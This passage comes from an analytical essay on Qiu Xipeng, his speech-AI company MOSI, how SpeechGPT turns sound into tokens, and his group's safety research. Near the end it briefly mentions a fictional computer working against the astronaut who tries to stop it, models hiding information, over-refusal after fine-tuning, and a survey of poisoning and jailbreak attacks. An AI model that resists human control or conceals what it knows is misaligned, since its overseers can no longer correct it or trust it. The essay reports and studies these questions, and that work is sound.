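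The universities also contribute. 上观新闻's *模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资，创始人邱锡鹏给出下一代AI新思考* (2026) credits the Shanghai Innovation Institution with supplying talent, compute and links to industry, though the article stays close to the company's own account. Under a December 2025 contract, Fudan licensed and transferred 17 patents and patent applications to MOSI for 17.5 million yuan, payable in instalments. A Fudan notice of 29 May 2026 records a first payment of 2 million yuan. The full price is less than 2% of what MOSI raised in October.

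There is no public sign yet of how much customers pay. Lü notes that the funding announcement gave no revenue, orders, paying customers or named clients. MOSI opened its developer platform to public testing only in July. One of its speech models has been downloaded more than a hundred thousand times, but downloads are free. MOSI also faces competition from ByteDance, which has already put a real-time audio and video model into its Doubao app, *National Business Daily* reports. The newspaper also quotes Pan Helin, an economist who advises China's industry ministry. He considers voice products fairly mature but expects adding vision to be much harder.

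### Tang Jie and Liu Zhiyuan

The interviewer asked Qiu whether he had missed his chance, since Tang Jie of Zhipu and Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest, professors of similar standing, now run companies that have listed on the stock market or are about to. Qiu said he had not. He said he respects both men and is on good terms with them, but that everyone makes decisions based on their own situation, and anyone who believes AGI is coming will find opportunities in every generation of the technology, even every year.

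Tang's history makes that answer less convincing. He told the Beijing summit that in 2019 his lab paused its work in two older fields, where it was doing well internationally, and moved to large models. Qiu later advised his own students to do much the same. But Tang also founded Zhipu in 2019, based on Tsinghua's research and more than three years before ChatGPT. He calls AGI a long-term investment with no quick wins, so the two men do not differ in patience. Tang looked ahead from inside a company, although Qiu's 2023 scheme assigned first performance to companies. Zhipu's GLM is now one of the models that Fudan offers its staff.

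Waiting did help Qiu's group, which spent 2023 and 2024 on speech and on combining different kinds of input. Tang said in January 2026 that multimodal models, his own included, had drawn little attention because most developers were working on text. This supports Qiu's claim that a university can work on what companies neglect. Investors also seem to see value in this work. They include Xinglian Capital, which the technology site Zhidongxi describes as a Zhipu-affiliated fund.

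On balance, Qiu's decision to found a company weakens the case he made in March 2023 that academia could surpass OpenAI. Looking further ahead helped his group choose a direction, but to pursue it at scale, he started a company and raised more than a billion yuan. He would probably say that this was always the plan, and his "Chinese OpenAI" does give the university a role as the source of people and ideas. In 2023, though, he did not mention needing a company. His head start may not last long either, since Tang has named combining sight, sound and other senses as one of Zhipu's priorities for 2026.

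## How does Qiu think AGI will come, and what does he say about its risks?

In March 2023 Qiu said AGI might become a reality in five to ten years. He hoped to use MOSS "as a pedestal that leads to artificial general intelligence", as quoted in Lin's *Professor: Only a matter of time before AGI becomes reality* (2023). In his textbook three years earlier, he had called human-like machine intelligence a distant prospect. ChatGPT and his own group's results had evidently changed his mind.

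Qiu didn't say what would count as AGI. Lin explains it as machine intelligence that can solve problems as well as a human, but that is the newspaper's definition. Qiu himself told Fudan University's newspaper that he wanted MOSS to become something real that resembled a science-fiction character. He also said that people would accept AGI as they now accept search engines. Neither statement includes a test that a system could pass or fail, so it will be hard to say in 2033 whether he was right.

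By July 2026 he was more careful. 澎湃新闻's *邱锡鹏：下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境* (2026) reports, mostly in paraphrase, what he said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called the future of technology very hard to predict. In one of the few direct quotations, he says of GPT, which looked like a major paradigm shift in 2023, "but it also came about bit by bit" (但它也是一点点走出来的).

The two positions are compatible, because step-by-step growth can happen within five to ten years. The sequence-to-sequence network, which the article lists as a forerunner of ChatGPT, dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. But if prediction is as hard as Qiu now says, his own five-to-ten-year forecast deserves little weight, and he doesn't seem to have repeated it. In the October 2026 interview on NetEase, he says only that AI is a very long-term matter and that many important problems remain unsolved.

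### Language and the situation around it

澎湃新闻 describes two camps of AI developers. One expects language models to stay at the core, with images, sound and video converted into a form the models can process. The other expects sight and sound to become a basic part of the system once AI moves into robots and other physical settings.

Qiu is closer to the first camp. He thinks intelligence still depends on language, because people use it to form abstract ideas and describe complicated relations. But he doesn't think turning every picture and sound into words is enough. He sees the hard part as aligning the modalities well enough for the model to capture how the different inputs relate. A model may correctly list the objects in a photo and transcribe a recording, yet fail to infer why the scene is happening.

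The article illustrates this with the phrase "it's fine" (没关系), which people can say to comfort someone or to hide disappointment. Listeners tell which is meant from tone, expression and what they know about the speaker. Qiu uses "context" to mean this whole situation around a remark, while developers often use it to mean the amount of text a model can read at once, which has grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Even a million-token transcript won't help a model interpret the phrase if it leaves out the tone of voice.

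He also expects models to need supporting software. A coding model works inside a "harness", a program that gives it the files, runs the code it writes and returns the test results. Qiu suggests that multimodal models need something similar to turn a messy scene into usable information. If a passenger in a car points and says "turn that off", the harness would have to match the words to the right second of video, identify what the passenger is pointing at and pass both to the model while the request still matters.

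MOSI is building a system along these lines, MOSS Live, which the company said in October 2026 was about to launch. According to 上观新闻, one model keeps watching, listening and talking while another reasons and carries out tasks. The article points out that speed matters because a model working from a scene a few seconds old may correctly answer a question that the user has already changed.

The comparison with coding has a weakness, though, because a multimodal harness can supply more information but will usually have a much poorer signal for correcting mistakes. A coding harness can run tests to check whether a program works, but no such test exists for whether someone who said "it's fine" was hiding disappointment.

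### How SpeechGPT turned sound into tokens

Qiu's group began working on this in 2023 with *SpeechGPT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to give a language model speech without redesigning it. Li is Li Shimin, now MOSI's chief executive, and Qiu is the last-named author.

The first step turns sound into tokens. HuBERT, a speech network from Meta, converts each 20-millisecond slice of audio into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with 1,000 typical patterns found in earlier recordings and keeps only the number of the closest pattern. If five slices in a row come out as 412, 412, 412, 87 and 87, the software merges the repeats and the model receives "412, 87".

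The group then added these 1,000 sound tokens to the vocabulary of LLaMA-13B, which already had 32,000 text tokens. Each new token needs its own row of 5,120 numbers in the model's input table, about 5 million numbers in all, which is tiny for a model with 13 billion parameters. From then on the model can predict the next token in the usual way, whether it stands for text or sound. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the sound tokens of a recording, training minimises

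loss = −Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

which is the ordinary language-model objective applied to sound.

In the first of three training stages, the model learned to continue sequences of sound tokens from about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, without transcripts. The second stage used about 9 million pairs of speech and text to teach it to transcribe speech and read text aloud. For the third, the group used dialogue data from MOSS to build about 38,000 examples of spoken conversation. These trained the model to transcribe a spoken question, write an answer and then produce the sound tokens for that answer. A separate program turns those tokens into audio.

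SpeechGPT therefore puts language at the centre, since written text comes between hearing and speaking. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignores tone and emotion, so it would probably treat a cheerful "it's fine" and a bitter one alike. This is its main weakness, and the one Qiu stressed three years later. SpeechGPT also couldn't hold a conversation of several turns. AnyGPT, the group's 2024 model, extended the same token method to images and music.

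Qiu is right that SpeechGPT came about a year before GPT-4o. The SpeechGPT paper appeared on 18 May 2023, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. His claim to have been first is too broad. Meta researchers had trained a language model on sound tokens in 2021, though it only continued the speech it was given and didn't follow instructions. SpeechGPT was certainly among the first to combine speech with a large model that followed instructions.

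The two systems also differed greatly in ability. OpenAI said GPT-4o used one network to take in and produce sound, answered in about a third of a second on average, and could recognize tone and express emotion.

### Does a model need a body?

Su Hao (2026) argues in *物理智能的使命，是把人还给人* that language is the wrong place to start. Su heads Fudan's institute for general physical intelligence and spoke at the same Shanghai conference as Qiu, but did not mention him. He calls language a mere projection of the world. People first handle things and then compress the experience into words, while a language model gets only the words. It can write that a dropped cup breaks without ever having felt a cup's weight. Su thinks this is largely why models state falsehoods with confidence, and that they need to make predictions, act on them and correct themselves based on what happens.

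He divides physical knowledge into six levels. The lower three are which objects exist, what state they are in and how they move. The upper three are what things are useful for, what goal to pursue and how to perform an action, such as carrying a full glass across a room without spilling it. The higher the level, the less data there is about it. Online video is plentiful but doesn't show force or touch, while data from real robots includes both but is scarce.

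This is a serious objection to Qiu's approach. Cross-modal alignment can only connect information that the model receives, and neither a microphone nor a camera measures how hard a hand is gripping. A robot lifting an elderly patient, one of Su's examples, needs that information. Qiu's argument is stronger for conversation, where the missing information is mostly tone, expression and history, which microphones, cameras and memory can capture.

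Qiu and Su differ less than the slogans suggest. Su wants to combine video, equations, robot data and human intuition in one model, and expects the breakthrough to come from gathering this knowledge, not from a new architecture. Qiu's OpenMoss Lab now lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot's, among its subjects. The two disagree mainly about which part of such a system should organise the others.

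### AI that helps build AI

At the July conference Qiu also suggested that AI may design the next generation of AI, an idea he calls "AI for AI". He wants to improve coding models and agents first, then let them help search for better designs for multimodal models. 澎湃新闻 adds that this doesn't mean AI can already develop its successor alone.

MOSI uses the phrase for something more modest. According to 上观新闻, some models generate speech, images and video, others judge and filter the results, and the best results go into the next round of training. The company released six versions of two models in one week of April 2026 and sees human checking as the next bottleneck.

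MOSI's version is already practical. Qiu's group did something similar in 2023, when it used OpenAI's models to write MOSS's training conversations and GPT-4 to rank MOSS's answers.

Qiu's larger idea is for AI to look for a better design, rather than only generate and filter data to train one that people have already chosen. He presents this as something to try once coding models and agents have improved. The accounts of his talk and of MOSI's plans contain no example of AI finding a better design.

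When models judge training data, they can pass their own errors on to the next model, a drawback neither article discusses. In 2023 the judge was a stronger model from another company. If MOSI's own models do the judging and one of them fails to detect sarcasm, it may approve mislabelled clips, and the next model will learn the same mistake. Human checkers are slow, but they can catch errors that the models share.

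### What Qiu has said about risk

Qiu has forecast AGI within a decade but seems to have said very little in public about its dangers. His main interviews since 2023 contain no substantial remarks on misuse, loss of control or how governments should regulate AI. This is weak evidence about what he thinks, because he may have discussed these subjects in lectures or on panels that nobody transcribed.

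His clearest statement about values dates from 5 March 2023, when Fudan University's newspaper asked what had been difficult about building MOSS. He said the group could still handle the engineering but might face greater difficulties later. To "give it values" (赋予它价值观) and all sorts of abilities, the group would need professionals to help with the design. Qiu treats values as something to design into a product, much like an ability, and doesn't say whose values they should be or how to check that the model has learned them.

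His other remarks are brief. *Q&A with MOSS artificial intelligence research team* (Lin, 2023) reports that the group would open its results to industry "under the premise of legal compliance", and the Fudan newspaper attributes the same condition to Qiu. He also said that big companies need not monopolise the technology, but he was explaining what a university lab could build, not warning about concentrated power. In July 2023 he told *Wenhui Daily* that MOSS had become more harmless, referring only to that chatbot's answers.

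The name of Qiu's model, MOSS, gave him an obvious opportunity to say more about AI's risks. In the first *Wandering Earth* film, a computer called MOSS follows a plan that abandons Earth and works against an astronaut who tries to stop it. When the question came up in 2023 of whether the real MOSS might one day do what the film's computer does, Qiu was "very optimistic that it will be able to", according to Lin. He was evidently thinking of the computer's abilities.

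At the July conference, Qiu used 对齐 ("alignment") to mean cross-modal alignment. Readers can easily mistake his 2026 remarks for statements about safety, because Chinese uses the same word for safety alignment. A model with perfect cross-modal alignment could still help a fraudster, perhaps more effectively because it reads the victim's mood so well.

A more immediate problem is that the glasses, cars and home devices in MOSI's plans will keep watching and listening, and will record people who never agreed to it. The company also hopes to get training data from real interactions. 上观新闻 says the assistant should respect the user's wishes and authorisation, but it doesn't mention bystanders or explain what happens to the recordings.

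### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Qiu's group has published more about safety than he has said about it in interviews. The most relevant paper is *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), by his doctoral student Cheng Qinyuan and others, with Qiu as last author. Cheng and colleagues wanted a chatbot to answer the questions it could and say when it didn't know the answer.

To do this, they first had to find out which questions a particular model could answer reliably. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model, answer each of a set of trivia questions ten times. If all ten answers were right, the question counted as known. Otherwise, the correct response became a statement that the model didn't know. This threshold is strict, since a question answered correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown. A looser one would make the model answer more questions and get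 more of them wrong.

The group then compared several ways of teaching the model this boundary, using about 11,000 new questions. A response counted as truthful if the model answered correctly or declined a question it couldn't answer. Just telling the model to decline such questions made about 67% of responses truthful. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples raised this to about 75%, but the model also refused some questions it could have answered. The best result, about 79%, came from generating ten responses and using a separately trained scoring model to choose one.

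Here a small, text-only model learned to recognise many gaps in its knowledge, although it still failed on about a fifth of the questions. This bears on Su's claim that a model without physical experience has no way of knowing when it is wrong. The results are dated, since the model was small even in 2024 and the questions had short factual answers. They also concern ignorance, so they don't show whether a more capable model would hide information it has.

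Two related tests came from the same group. HalluQA (2023) has 450 Chinese questions designed to draw false statements from models, and 18 of the 24 models tested avoided such statements in less than half of their answers. SIUO (2024) tests combinations of pictures and text. As Cheng explains, a picture and a sentence that are each safe can together lead to an unsafe response. For example, someone might send a photo taken at the edge of a roof and ask how to step back for a better shot. This is one case that involves both kinds of alignment, because a model that fails to connect the picture with the words can't detect the danger.

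Qiu also co-authored *Safety at Scale* (2025), a long survey with more than forty authors, led by his Fudan colleague Ma Xingjun. It covers attacks on large models and defences against them, including poisoned training data, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and weaknesses specific to agents. His co-authorship shows that he was willing to support a broad account of these risks, and he is probably aware of them. But it doesn't show which parts he wrote, how likely he thinks the dangers are, or what he would do about them.
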